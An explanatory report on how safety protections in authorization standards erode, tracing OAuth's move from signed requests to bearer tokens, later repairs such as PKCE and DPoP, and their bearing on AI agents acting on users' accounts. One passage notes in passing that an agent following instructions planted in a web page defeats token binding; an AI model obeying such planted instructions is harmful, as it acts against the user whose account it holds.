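# How safety properties survive or erode in agent authorization standards

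## What an authorization standard fixes and what it leaves open

An authorization standard is a published set of rules for giving software limited access to something a person or company controls, such as a mailbox, a bank account or a folder of files. The best-known example is OAuth, which lets a person connect an application to an account without sharing the password. Developers now apply these standards to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. When an agent pays an invoice or deletes a file, the rules help determine whether it was authorized to do so and whether anyone had to agree first.

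Most such rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most Internet protocol standards and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. Even when nearly everyone involved thinks a protection is sensible, the final standard may require it, recommend it, or omit it, and a weak choice can last for decades. The agent protocols are too new to show the long-term effects of their weak choices, but OAuth and TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, have longer records.

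### One request, from the agent to the action

Before OAuth, an application that wanted someone's data typically asked for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) notes that the application had to store the password, that it gained far more access than it needed, and that the owner could revoke this access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a limited grant of access.

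Hardt defines four roles. The user owns the account, and the client is the application that wants to get in. The authorization server asks for consent, applies policy and issues tokens; the resource server holds the data or performs the action, and checks the token. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose ways of applying existing standards to agents, and they put the agent in the client's place. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment in an online calendar. Under the variant that Hardt calls the authorization code grant, the request runs as follows:

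1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the authorization server, with an identifier for the agent and the scope it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of access, say "edit calendar".
2. The authorization server checks who the user is and obtains a decision, normally by showing the request and waiting for a yes or no.
3. After a yes, the server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code. Hardt recommends that the code live for ten minutes at most.
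4. The agent's software presents the code directly to the authorization server, proves its own identity if it has credentials to do so, and receives an access token.
5. It sends the token to the calendar service, which is the resource server here, along with the instruction to move the appointment.
6. The calendar service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request, then moves the appointment.

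The user takes part only in step 2, where they agree to "edit calendar". The same token would also permit deleting every appointment in the year. The authorization server need not ask the user at all. It can instead proceed, in Hardt's words, "by establishing approval via other means", which leaves room for an administrator's blanket consent.

Hardt's framework leaves much else open, including what a token contains, how the resource server validates it and which scopes exist, so each authorization server defines its own scopes. Hardt warned that this would likely produce a wide range of implementations that cannot work together, and expected later documents to narrow the choices. A document that fixes the options for a particular use is called a profile.

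### Five properties to check

A safety property is a checkable guarantee that a protocol gives, such as "the calendar service rejects the agent's token if any other software presents it." "The agent behaves responsibly" is not a safety property, because nobody can test it against a specification. Five properties matter most when an agent acts on someone's account: a stolen token is useless, access is no wider than the task requires, a person approved the exact action, the user can withdraw permission, and the record shows who acted for whom.

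Theft is the best understood of these problems. Hardt's framework leaves the form of the token to companion documents. One of them, which shares its main title, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines the bearer token, a token that works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares it to cash. The alternative is a sender-constrained token, which works only for software that also proves it holds a particular cryptographic key.

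*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to build such a token. The client holds a public and a private key. When it requests a token, it attaches a short signed statement, and the authorization server ties the new token to the public key. With every later request, the client sends a new statement, signed with the private key, that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The resource server refuses the request if the signing key does not match the one tied to the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the statement. Malicious code running inside the client can still produce one, a threat the specification places out of scope. The protection also does not help when an agent follows instructions planted in a web page, because the agent holds the right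 key.

Hardt advises clients to request the minimum access they need and allows servers to grant less than a client requested. Neither provision helps if the calendar service offers only a single scope called "full access". In January 2025, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, still only recommended minimum privilege, and it also recommended sender-constrained tokens without requiring them.

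An OAuth token ordinarily records consent to a category of actions, so it doesn't show that the user approved a specific one. Agent software can display its own confirmation box before a risky step, but Kasselman and colleagues do not count that as authorization. They want the agent to route the user's answer through the authorization server, for example with a notification on the user's phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary in the middle of a task.

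The ability to withdraw access was one of the original reasons for OAuth, but how quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on the type of token. A resource server that checks each token with the authorization server can detect a withdrawal at the next request. One that accepts self-contained signed tokens may keep accepting them until they expire, unless it is told to stop. Kasselman and colleagues require any service that receives a revocation notice to act on it without undue delay, but they don't require services to subscribe to the notices.

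To record who acted for whom, the same proposal puts the agent's identity in one field of the token and the user's in another, and requires tamper-evident logs that include both. With a bearer token, these logs can still name the wrong software. They identify the client that received the token, and Hardt concedes that the framework gives a resource server no way to confirm that the same client is presenting it.

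### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

A few capitalised words determine whether an implementer has to provide any of this. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD permits a different course for valid reasons, once the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY, or OPTIONAL, leaves a free choice, so one vendor might include an item because its customers want it while another leaves it out. Optionality is the practice of permitting a protection without requiring it.

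Bradner adds that software with an optional feature must be ready to work with software that lacks it, perhaps with reduced functionality. This is harmless for most features, but when the feature is a protection, the reduced functionality is an unprotected exchange, and one careless party can remove the protection for both. Bradner also warned that the security effects of ignoring a SHOULD may be very subtle, and that most implementers will have missed the discussion behind the text. Many implementers are therefore poorly placed to judge whether they can safely ignore one.

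*Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) sets out the IETF's security policy and traces it to an April 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts. The question there was whether standards should support "export" grade security, meaning deliberately weak encryption. An overwhelming consensus favoured the best security available, regardless of national policies. The IETF later extended this "Danvers Doctrine" to the security of all its protocols.

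Schiller requires a protection to be mandatory to implement, which means that every conforming product has to contain it, but not mandatory to use, which would mean that it also has to be on. Schiller thought it reasonable to let the people who deploy a product switch security off, for instance in a closed network where it reduces performance. Schiller still wanted it included because protocols meant for closed networks keep ending up on the open Internet, and by then it is too late to add what is missing. That argument holds up well, but it doesn't settle whether a protection should be on when an implementer or user makes no choice, so every product can contain a protection that is active in very few of them.

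The OAuth documents of October 2012 require TLS in some places and only recommend it in another. Jones and Hardt require developers both to implement TLS and to use it with bearer tokens. Hardt requires it for requests to the authorization server, but only recommends it for the client address where the browser delivers the one-time code. Hardt explains that requiring TLS there was then "a significant hurdle for many client developers".

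### Who writes the rules, and who can enforce them

Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form of working document, but it has no standing until a working group adopts it. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is still an individual draft, so its MUSTs are not binding, and it lapses in January 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced. A working group revises the drafts it adopts, and a steering group, the IESG, must then approve them before they become standards. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group held several online meetings in September 2026, with more due in October, to examine whether some of its old assumptions still hold as agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there does not mean the group has accepted it.

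*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that IETF groups decide by rough consensus rather than majority vote, and that participants may hum for or against a proposal to help the chair gauge opinion in the room. Resnick also records a growing complaint that consensus produces documents full of compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve, but thinks a group with that problem is not really practising rough consensus. Still, a group stuck on whether to require a protection may be tempted to make it optional, because both sides can accept that.

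Participants speak as individuals, but many do the work on an employer's time, and a document's front page usually names their employer. The agent proposal lists people from AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security, some of which sell identity products. These listed affiliations are weak evidence of motive. For example, in the same month of 2012, Hardt was listed as a Microsoft employee on the OAuth framework and as independent on its bearer-token companion.

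The IETF cannot make anyone follow its standards. Schiller starts from the fact that no central authority is responsible for security across the Internet. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that their newer requirements might break existing systems, and can only recommend that implementers upgrade as soon as feasible. Enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a large customer or a platform that refuses to connect to weak software.

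### Lock-in

A choice is subject to lock-in when it persists because so much deployed software (the installed base) depends on it that no one party will accept the expense and disruption of changing it (the switching cost). In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the IETF's sister body, the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) include new hardware, retraining, interference with existing tools and changes to a business model in switching costs. They find that a protocol spreads more easily if early adopters benefit before anyone else adopts it. The worst case is a "flag day", when everyone has to change at once.

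If the calendar service stops accepting bearer tokens, every application that cannot yet sign its requests will stop working. Until then, the makers of those applications gain little by adding signatures. Let *c* be the burden of switching for one party, *a* the benefit to that party of switching alone, and *b* its benefit if everyone switches. Lock-in occurs when *a* is smaller than *c* but *b* is larger than *c*. Nobody switches alone, however large *b* is, although everyone would be better off switching together. If *b* is also smaller than *c*, the weak option survives through plain preference, because its users do not value the stronger one enough to switch.

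### Three suspected causes, and the case for flexibility

Insiders tend to blame vendor interests first when protections erode. They claim that companies weaken protections that would lose them money or customers. If so, the weakened protections should be ones that would have hurt the objecting companies' business, and the working groups' records should include the objections. OAuth 2.0's lead editor left the project in 2012 in a dispute over its direction, which is at least a reason to investigate. Cases in which companies pushed for a costly protection, or opposed one and lost, would count against the claim.

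Protections might also erode without any such motive, because they are optional. If so, protections that a standard permits but doesn't require will go largely unused, whatever the intent. Comparing similar protections in optional and required form would test this. The remaining possible cause is speed. If a protocol reaches users before its protections exist, it builds an installed base without them, and protections added later have to be optional. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, gained its authorization rules only after launch. Finding the same weaknesses in standards developed slowly and carefully would be evidence against speed as a cause.

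The possible causes are hard to separate because optionality may often be how the others take effect. A company that dislikes a requirement can settle for a MAY, and a group in a hurry can leave its hardest question optional. The most informative cases will be those where a protection became optional even though no vendor objected and nobody was rushing.

Thaler and Aboba give a reason to doubt that erosion is a failure. Comparing protocols that spread with others that did not, they conclude that initial success depends mainly on meeting a real need and on letting people adopt the protocol piecemeal. Security and good design seem to matter little at that stage, and many successful protocols would not pass the IESG's review today. The early web sent passwords in the clear. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, misused its cipher but spread anyway, because there was no alternative and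 each network could turn it on independently. A strict standard protects no one unless people adopt it, while a flawed one that spreads can be repaired in later versions if its design is extensible.

That is a serious argument, but the cases don't fully support it. They show that protocols with weak security were still adopted, but not that strong security would have prevented adoption. TACACS+, a protocol for controlling logins to network equipment, supported encryption and lost to the weaker RADIUS. Thaler and Aboba attribute this to RADIUS's early openness, without citing encryption as a factor. SSH, a tool for secure remote login, won because it was easier to deploy than its rivals. Although its first version had a serious flaw, SSH was a security product that people wanted.

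Sources also disagree about when a protocol can still be repaired. Thaler and Aboba observe that vulnerabilities often interest attackers only after a protocol has spread, which suggests that designers have some time for repairs. Schiller had argued six years earlier that repair comes too late once a protocol is widely deployed. Extensibility does not resolve this disagreement, because it lets designers add a better version but does not remove the old one. Somebody still has to turn the old version off and deal with whatever stops working.

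## OAuth 2.0 drops request signatures, 2009 to 2012

OAuth 2.0 left out a defence against stolen tokens that OAuth 1.0 had included. A small group of web developers wrote OAuth 1.0 outside the IETF and settled its text in October 2007. It let an application sign each request with secrets that it never sent with the request. In OAuth 2.0, the application just attaches a bearer token. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012 as Hardt's framework, RFC 6749, and a companion by Jones and Hardt, RFC 6750. People argued over the change for three years, largely on public mailing lists, so their positions at the time can be compared with their later explanations.

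### How OAuth 1.0 signed a request

Eran Hammer-Lahav, who later shortened the name to Hammer, edited both the IETF's text of OAuth 1.0 and most drafts of OAuth 2.0. Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol*, uses the example of Jane, who wants a printing website to print a photo that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing site holds two identifiers, each with a matching secret. One pair belongs to the printing site itself, and the other represents Jane's permission. The printing site sends both identifiers with its request and uses the secrets to sign it:

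1. It collects the request's parameters from the web address, the OAuth header and, if the request submits a form, the body.
2. It percent-encodes each name and value (a space becomes "%20"), sorts the pairs by name and then by value, and joins them into one string.
3. It takes the method (here GET), the address in a standard form and the string from step 2, percent-encodes them again, and joins them with "&" signs. The result is the base string, *b*.
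4. It joins the two secrets with another "&" to make a key, *k*, and computes HMAC-SHA1(*k*, *b*), a short code that nobody can work out without the key.
5. It adds this code to the request as the signature.

The request also carries the time and a nonce, a random string that the client never reuses with the same time and token. The photo site has both secrets, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. It must also check that it has not already received the same combination of nonce, time and token.

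The two sites have to build exactly the same base string, or the signatures won't match. For instance, a space in a form can arrive as "+", has to become "%20" in step 2, and turns into "%2520" in step 3, when the percent sign gets encoded. If a developer made a mistake here, the server refused the request and did not have to explain why. Even the specification's own examples had incorrect signatures. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2010), a reader reported them in October 2010, and the IETF confirmed the error more than a year later.

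Signing also made services harder to explore. Developers often test a service by typing an address into a browser, but a browser cannot sign the request by itself. Willison, in *Items tagged oauth*, called this one of OAuth's downsides and pointed to a proxy that signed requests.

People disagreed about what was to blame. David Recordon of Facebook thought that generating signatures was too difficult. Laurie (2010), who worked at Google, blamed the companies promoting OAuth for not providing libraries, ready-made code that would have handled the tricky parts. Laurie wrote that OAuth seemed unique among security protocols in "expecting everyone to bake it themselves". If Laurie was right, better tools might have kept signatures in OAuth.

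### The same request in a leaked log

Suppose the photo site logs full requests and someone obtains a copy of the log. The OAuth 1.0 entry contains the address of Jane's photo, the two identifiers, the time, the nonce and the signature, but neither secret. The OAuth 2.0 entry contains the same address and a bearer token.

| What the finder tries | OAuth 1.0, signed with HMAC-SHA1 | OAuth 2.0, bearer token |
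|---|---|---|
| Repeating the logged request | Fails, because the server has already seen the nonce | Works until the token expires or Jane withdraws permission |
| Requesting a different photo | Fails, because a new signature requires both secrets | Works if the token's scope covers that photo |
| Deleting the photo | Fails for lack of the secrets | Works if the scope includes deletion |

The last column also applies to an agent that uses MCP, which relies on bearer tokens. How much expiry limits the damage depends on the server. Google's access tokens typically lasted an hour or less in early 2013, while the printing site in the OAuth 1.0 example can keep using the same credentials for as long as Jane's permission lasts.

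Signatures were already optional in OAuth 1.0, before anyone began work on OAuth 2.0. Hammer-Lahav's specification offers three methods for authenticating requests and requires none of them. Two produce real signatures. The third, PLAINTEXT, sends the two secrets and relies on TLS to hide them in transit. Leaking a log of PLAINTEXT requests would do more harm than leaking a log of bearer tokens, because it would expose the printing site's own secret as well as the one for Jane's permission.

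### WRAP leaves the cryptography to TLS

In August 2009 Dick Hardt, then at Microsoft, began showing members of the OAuth community an alternative he was developing with Brian Eaton of Google and Allen Tom of Yahoo. It was first called Simple OAuth and later OAuth WRAP. *OAuth Web Resource Authorization Profiles* (Hardt, Tom and colleagues, 2010) drops the request signature. The client presents a short-lived bearer token, and when that expires it uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another. It always sends the refresh token over an encrypted connection.

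The WRAP specification addressed the risk of a leaked log. It recommended sending the access token in a particular header because web software handles that header carefully in caches and logs, and it said that services SHOULD take precautions against recording tokens. But it also allowed services to accept the token in the web address, which servers routinely log.

The design met an immediate commercial need. Microsoft announced in *Web Resource Authorization Protocol (WRAP) and Simple Web Token (SWT)* that its Access Control Service already used WRAP. Hammer-Lahav wrote in November 2009 that WRAP's designers had product release schedules and could not wait for the IETF working group to address their needs. He expected the group's own drafts to make WRAP irrelevant before it became widely known, but the OAuth Wiki's *OAuth WRAP* describes WRAP as the basis for OAuth 2.0.

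### The working group takes signatures out of the core

The first OAuth 2.0 draft submitted to the IETF covered both bearer tokens and signed requests. The working group's first version, *OAuth 2.0* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), lists contributors from Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. Hammer-Lahav then removed the signature text so that the group could concentrate on the other parts. He meant to put it back as an optional feature, and believed that the group had agreed to this at a meeting in Anaheim.

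By September 2010 Hammer-Lahav considered the other parts nearly finished and announced that the next draft would include signatures. Google argued that a method for signing web requests belonged in a separate document because it would be useful well beyond OAuth. It also thought that waiting for agreement on a method would be a mistake. Hammer-Lahav replied that a short delay would do no harm because companies were already releasing products based on the current draft. Another participant wanted to keep to what they called "the original agreement" to move signatures out of the core document.

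Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *Basic signature support in the core specification*, then asked everyone to state a preference. James Manger of Telstra, a telecommunications company, favoured a signing mechanism, but not inside OAuth. The OAuth 1.0 mechanism used two keys and parameter names specific to OAuth, and Manger saw no single sensible replacement, because some uses would need a signature over the body and others a signature that fits in a web address. Hammer-Lahav agreed that there would be several mechanisms. He wanted the group to simplify the OAuth 1.0 mechanism and include it, and if the group could not agree on one, he wrote, "I want us to provide options". He objected absolutely to a specification that would lead a new reader to think bearer tokens were the default.

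Hardt answered that the draft was already a complete protocol for many existing uses. Anyone who needed more, he said, could require signatures and refer to a separate specification, just as bearer tokens refer to TLS. Hammer-Lahav called a bare reference to TLS a recipe for disaster, because developers often implement it incorrectly in client software. Yaron Goland, who also co-wrote WRAP, explained in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens* that some websites have expired or unrecognised certificates, and developers who get tired of the resulting errors switch off certificate checking. The client will then connect to an impostor and send it the token. Goland asked whether OAuth needed a second layer of defence against this.

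Hammer-Lahav also considered clients that follow links to servers they have not contacted before. Such a client would have to determine whether it could safely send its bearer token to each new address. A signed request sent to the wrong server would not give that server a reusable credential.

The core document still left out signatures. Bearer tokens also went into a separate document, and Hardt later recalled that Hammer-Lahav had insisted on this. Formally, the two kinds of token had the same standing, since each would have its own companion document.

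### The MAC token that nobody finished

The companion document for signatures defined a MAC token, named after message authentication codes, which include HMAC. Hammer-Lahav's first draft for the IETF was not compatible with OAuth 1.0 signatures. The version the working group adopted in May 2011 added two co-authors, Adam Barth of Google and Ben Adida of Mozilla. *HTTP Authentication* (Barth and Adida, 2011) describes a general way to authenticate web requests, with extensions for cookies and OAuth.

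The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Message Authentication Code (MAC) Tokens* (2014) records long gaps in the MAC draft's history. The draft expired in November 2011 and returned in February 2012. Between those dates, Hammer-Lahav commented on the bearer-token document during its final public review (*Last Call*, 2012). By August 2012, the MAC draft had no editor.

William Mills wanted to complete the MAC draft and thought it was very close to done. John Bradley, another member of the group, said that people had never been able to agree on what it was protecting against. Some wanted to authenticate requests over unencrypted connections. Others wanted to protect a request as it passed through several intermediaries, since TLS covers only one connection at a time. Hardt asked who was interested in MAC at all, because anyone who preferred that model could use OAuth 1.0. Early the next year, Phil Hunt objected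 to using the draft as a starting point because it ignored newer libraries that developers already had. He also said that earlier attempts to code it had caused trouble.

Richer, Mills and colleagues published the last version of *OAuth 2.0 Message Authentication Code (MAC) Tokens* in January 2014. The draft expired that July without becoming a standard. Years passed before the OAuth working group completed DPoP, the signing method that Fett and colleagues published in 2023.

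### Hammer-Lahav resigns

In July 2012, three months before publication, Hammer-Lahav resigned as lead author and editor, left the working group and took his name off the specification. He was still listed as editor in June, with Recordon and Hardt as co-authors. A news report reposted as *OAuth 2.0* (2012) quotes him as saying that, compared with OAuth 1.0, the new version was "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure".

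He repeated his security complaint from 2010. In the excerpts Sporny (2012) circulated in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, Hammer-Lahav writes that version 2.0 removed all cryptography from the protocol and "relies solely on TLS", which made its tokens "inherently less secure as specified". He expected major security failures within a couple of years. He also argued that version 2.0 was not much simpler for developers, because they now had to track and renew expiring tokens.

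Hammer-Lahav was just as unhappy with the way the group handled disagreement. In *oAuth 2.0 / Eran Hammer's Resignation*, a discussion Willmott (2012) started among developers, one of them quotes Hammer-Lahav as writing that the compromises produced a specification that "fails to deliver its two main goals – security and interoperability". These compromises included renaming the protocol a framework and adding the warning about "non-interoperable implementations" that Insane Coding (2013) quotes from RFC 6749.

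Hammer-Lahav thought these compromises came from a clash of cultures between web companies, which wanted one simple protocol, and companies serving large organisations, which wanted something they could fit around existing systems. He also accused the enterprise side of favouring a blueprint because it would create a market for consulting and integration work.

Jordan Reed, an enterprise software developer who took part in the discussion, recognised some of this. Early drafts had set out exactly how to combine OAuth with SAML, an older standard for passing on proof of a login. Then other organisations asked how their login systems would fit in, and the text became more abstract until it described only what an extension could do. Reed, whose company had built two such combinations for OAuth 1.0, would have liked a standard one.

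The clash between web and enterprise is a much weaker explanation for the loss of signatures. Ed Anuff guessed that web developers had wanted to get rid of them, and Mike Schinkel, who worked only on the web, agreed that signatures were a nuisance. Jesse Emery thought that enterprises might also have disliked being told how to sign. So enterprise requirements probably account for many of the open choices Hammer-Lahav complained about, and ordinary web developers for the bearer token, his other main complaint.

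### The case for OAuth 2.0

Tim Bray, then at Google, defended OAuth 2.0 from experience. A large and growing share of Google's services accepted only OAuth 2.0, many people used them with all kinds of software, and some of the services handled large sums of money. Google's security staff, whom Bray described as exceptionally paranoid, were satisfied with bearer tokens. Bray thought the tokens were sensible as long as the connection was encrypted. Without encryption, he argued, an eavesdropper could read the private data anyway, which would be a worse problem than stolen tokens.

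TLS protects tokens well against eavesdropping, but not against a leaked log or being sent to the wrong server, because it does not protect a token after it arrives. Bray also conceded that the specification was too big and said that Google would build only the parts it needed. One of his readers objected that Google was a poor test because a company of that size could make any protocol work, whereas a small company needed one that worked without security expertise.

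The incompatibility between OAuth 2.0 implementations was real but tolerable. In *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), the project manager of the OAuth server at Yandex, the Russian internet company, complained about how many details the specification left to implementers, including the addresses where a client should find the server. In *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API*, Parecki (2015) agreed that most implementations could not work together, but found them similar enough that developers had few new concepts to learn when moving between them.

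A stronger defence is that simplicity brought adoption, and that adoption stopped people from handing over their passwords. Supporters of WRAP argued in 2009 that a simpler protocol would be adopted more widely, and one of OAuth's early organisers judged that year that signing held back adoption more than any other part of the protocol. A service that uses bearer tokens is safer than one that collects passwords, and Bray listed the absence of passwords among the gains at Google.

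But the same organiser reported that under version 1.0, the number of sites that had stopped collecting other sites' passwords had multiplied since OAuth's launch. In 2010 Twitter moved its developers to the signed protocol, which Hammer-Lahav took as proof that developers would cope if they had enough incentive. In September 2008 Willison caught Google asking for people's Hotmail and Yahoo passwords even though both services already offered a safe way to share contacts, so the protocol was not always the obstacle.

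WRAP brought some password sharing back. In one of its profiles, the user types a username and password into an installed application, which exchanges them for tokens. RFC 6749 kept a version of this profile. The application no longer needs to store the password, but it still sees it. Bearer tokens probably sped up adoption, given how many developers complained about signing. It is much less clear that password sharing would have continued without bearer tokens.

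### What the dispute says about the three causes

The best-documented reason for dropping signatures is that developers found signing hard, which people on both sides acknowledged at the time. This is not one of the three suspected causes. In a 2010 blog post quoted in LinuxSecurity's *OAuth 2.0 API security tool used by Facebook too easy to crack*, Hammer-Lahav said the people behind OAuth 2.0 cared and were some of the brightest security minds on the web, but that they "just gave up".

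The evidence for vendor interests is weaker. Microsoft had a product that depended on WRAP, and Google openly opposed delaying the core document. However, Google's stated objections were about timing and where the text belonged, and Google employees were drafting signature standards of their own. Employees of the same company also took different sides. Yahoo employed both Hammer-Lahav and Tom, and Google employed both Eaton, who helped write WRAP, and Barth, who helped write the MAC draft. Hammer-Lahav charged that enterprise vendors wanted complexity so they could sell consulting, but this is his inference about their motives, and it concerns the framework's many options more than its missing signatures.

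Haste is a better supported explanation for the loss of signatures. WRAP did not wait for the working group, and companies released products based on drafts that had no signatures. Anuff observed in 2012 that most public web implementations seemed to follow drafts from around number 10, which was the current draft when Hammer-Lahav tried to restore signatures. But the group then took another 25 months to publish, which was enough time to write a signing method if its members had agreed on one. Haste probably mattered more because it led companies to deploy bearer tokens than because it left too little time to write a signing method.

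Making signatures optional helps explain why they never returned. Hardly anyone in the 2010 debate opposed signing itself, and several people who wanted it out of the core document expected it to appear elsewhere. Once OAuth 2.0 could be published without signing, work on it depended on a few volunteers who disagreed about its purpose. During the discussion of the resignation, Rob Richards advised anyone who missed signatures to use OAuth 2.0 with the HMAC extension, which was then an unfinished draft without an editor. The finished alternative was OAuth 1.0, which RFC 6749 declared obsolete two months later.

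## OAuth's repairs and the stricter profile used by banks, 2012 to 2026

Hammer-Lahav left the OAuth project in 2012, expecting major security failures within a couple of years. The IETF working group spent the next decade repairing OAuth 2.0 through separate documents, while the two RFCs of October 2012 remained in force. Developers who read only those RFCs would not have learned about any of the repairs.

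| Repair | What it does | Published | Years after OAuth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKCE (RFC 7636) | Makes an intercepted one-time code useless | September 2015 | 3 |
| Token Binding (RFCs 8471 to 8473) | Ties tokens and cookies to a key that the browser holds | October 2018 | 6 |
| Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) | Ties tokens to the client's certificate | February 2020 | 7 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties tokens to a key that signs a statement for each request | September 2023 | 11 |
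| RFC 9700 | Collects the security rules in one document | January 2025 | 12 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Replaces both RFCs of 2012 | Still a draft | 14 so far |

Open banking went another way. Regulators and banks in several countries adopted FAPI, a profile of OAuth that makes most of these protections compulsory.

### A token in the browser's address

RFC 6749 included the implicit grant for applications that run entirely inside a web page. In 2012 a script on one website could not reliably send requests to a server on another, so it had trouble exchanging a one-time code for a token. The implicit grant skips that exchange. Once the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with the access token in the address, after a "#", where the application's script reads it.

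Browsers keep addresses in their history and can pass parts of them on when they follow a redirect, so a token in an address may leak. The application also cannot easily tell whether the token came from the authorization server or an attacker. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe both problems and add that no standard method exists for binding a token to one client when it arrives this way. They also note that browsers have changed how they treat the part of an address after the "#" during a redirect, which altered the assumptions behind the grant.

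In OAuth 2.0's early days, attackers were already interested in credentials that pass through a browser. Dark Reading reported that Egor Homakov had combined a weakness in Facebook's OAuth login with a bug in Chrome to obtain credentials for any application the victim had previously authorised. Homakov proposed fixes directly to Facebook, reasoning that it was the biggest provider and its decisions mattered.

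### How PKCE protects the one-time code

The authorization code grant, extended with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), replaces the implicit grant. The IETF designed PKCE for installed applications, such as those on phones. These are public clients, which cannot keep a secret because anyone can take a copy of the application apart. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019) explains that an attacker can therefore exchange the one-time code for a token directly if the code leaks on its way back to a public client.

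Codes can leak on phones because an application may ask to receive them at a private type of address, such as one that begins with its own name. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, warn that many operating systems don't stop a second application from claiming the same type of address. PKCE makes the code useless to that second application:

1. The client generates a long random string, the verifier *v*, and keeps it.
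2. It computes a challenge, *c* = SHA-256(*v*), and sends *c* with its request for permission. SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but, in practice, impossible to reverse.
3. The authorization server stores *c* alongside the one-time code that it issues.
4. The browser carries the code back to the client.
5. The client sends the code and *v* directly to the authorization server.
6. The server computes SHA-256(*v*) and issues a token only if the result equals *c*.

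Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 cannot work out *v*, even if they also read *c* in step 2. PKCE also had a "plain" mode in which the client sent *v* itself in step 2. That mode fails if an attacker can read the request, and OAuth 2.1 removes it.

Making PKCE optional created a new weakness. A server that also accepts clients without PKCE has to determine from the first request whether a client uses it. If an attacker removes *c* from that request, a carelessly implemented server skips the check in step 6. This is a downgrade, in which two parties that both support a protection end up without it. Lodderstedt and colleagues now require servers to refuse a verifier if the first request contained no challenge.

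PKCE protects only the code. The token that the client receives in step 6 can still be an ordinary bearer token.

### One set of rules after twelve years

By the time PKCE appeared, a developer had to gather OAuth's security rules from several places, including the main standard and a separate threat model, which had more of them. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), in *OAuch*, counted 49 threats in the threat model alone. RFC 9700 brought the advice together 12 years and three months after OAuth 2.0. Its published text grew out of revision 29, according to the IETF's record of the document's history, *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (2025).

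RFC 9700 requires authorization servers to support PKCE and public clients to use it. It only recommends PKCE for clients that can keep a secret, such as an application on a company's own server. Clients MUST NOT use the password grant, in which users type their password into the application, and SHOULD NOT use the implicit grant unless they prevent token leaks and token injection by other means.

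The difference may partly reflect how many services offered each grant. Among 100 providers that Philippaerts and colleagues tested, 3 supported the password grant and 37 supported the implicit grant, although the working group's draft advice had deprecated both since 2019. Banning the password grant outright would therefore have affected far fewer services than banning the implicit grant. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and there are also technical reasons. The password grant exposes the user's password by design, while developers can at least try to contain leaks from the implicit grant.

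OAuth 2.1 is meant to replace the 2012 documents. It merges them with PKCE, RFC 9700 and the separate rules for installed applications. It drops the implicit and password grants, makes PKCE part of the authorization code grant and no longer lets clients put bearer tokens in a URL's query string.

The OAuth 2.1 editors told the IETF's 122nd meeting, in March 2025, that they planned to start the working group's final review before the next meeting that July. In September 2026 they were on revision 16, the section on browser applications was still marked "TODO", and the group's schedule called for sending the draft to the IESG in December 2026. MCP adopted OAuth 2.1 while it was still a draft, making it the protocol's framework for authorization over the web in March 2025 (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*).

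Features that a new standard drops can remain on existing servers. For example, OAuth 2.0 clients often repeat their return address when they exchange an authorization code for a token. PKCE makes this unnecessary, so OAuth 2.1 drops it. But Hardt and colleagues require servers that support both versions to keep accepting and checking the address from older clients. They also warn that a client that follows only OAuth 2.1 will not work with a server that still expects the address.

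### What providers had actually implemented

The best public measurement of this comes from Philippaerts and colleagues, who built a tool that behaves like an ordinary client and checks how a provider responds. In one test, the tool requests a token without authenticating, and the provider fails if it issues one. The researchers ran up to 113 tests on each of 100 live providers, 75 of them drawn from the 10,000 most popular websites.

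Only 21 supported PKCE, seven years after the IETF published it. Support was 45% among providers that also offered OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and 15% among the rest. Providers became more compliant over the next couple of years, so these figures probably understate current support, but they are still useful for comparing how often providers implemented requirements of different strengths. The table gives the share of tests that providers failed.

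| Where the requirement appears | MUST | SHOULD | MAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 framework (2012) | 20% | 41% | 51% |
| Draft of what became RFC 9700 | 40% | 66% | 86% |
| All documents tested | 20% | 56% | 81% |

Weaker wording goes with more failures in every row, as one would expect if providers skip optional protections. This doesn't prove that the wording causes the failures, because standards writers may reserve SHOULD and MAY for protections that are harder to build or matter less, which providers would skip anyway. Lack of resources is a poor explanation, since providers among the 200 most popular sites failed about as many tests as those outside the top 10,000.

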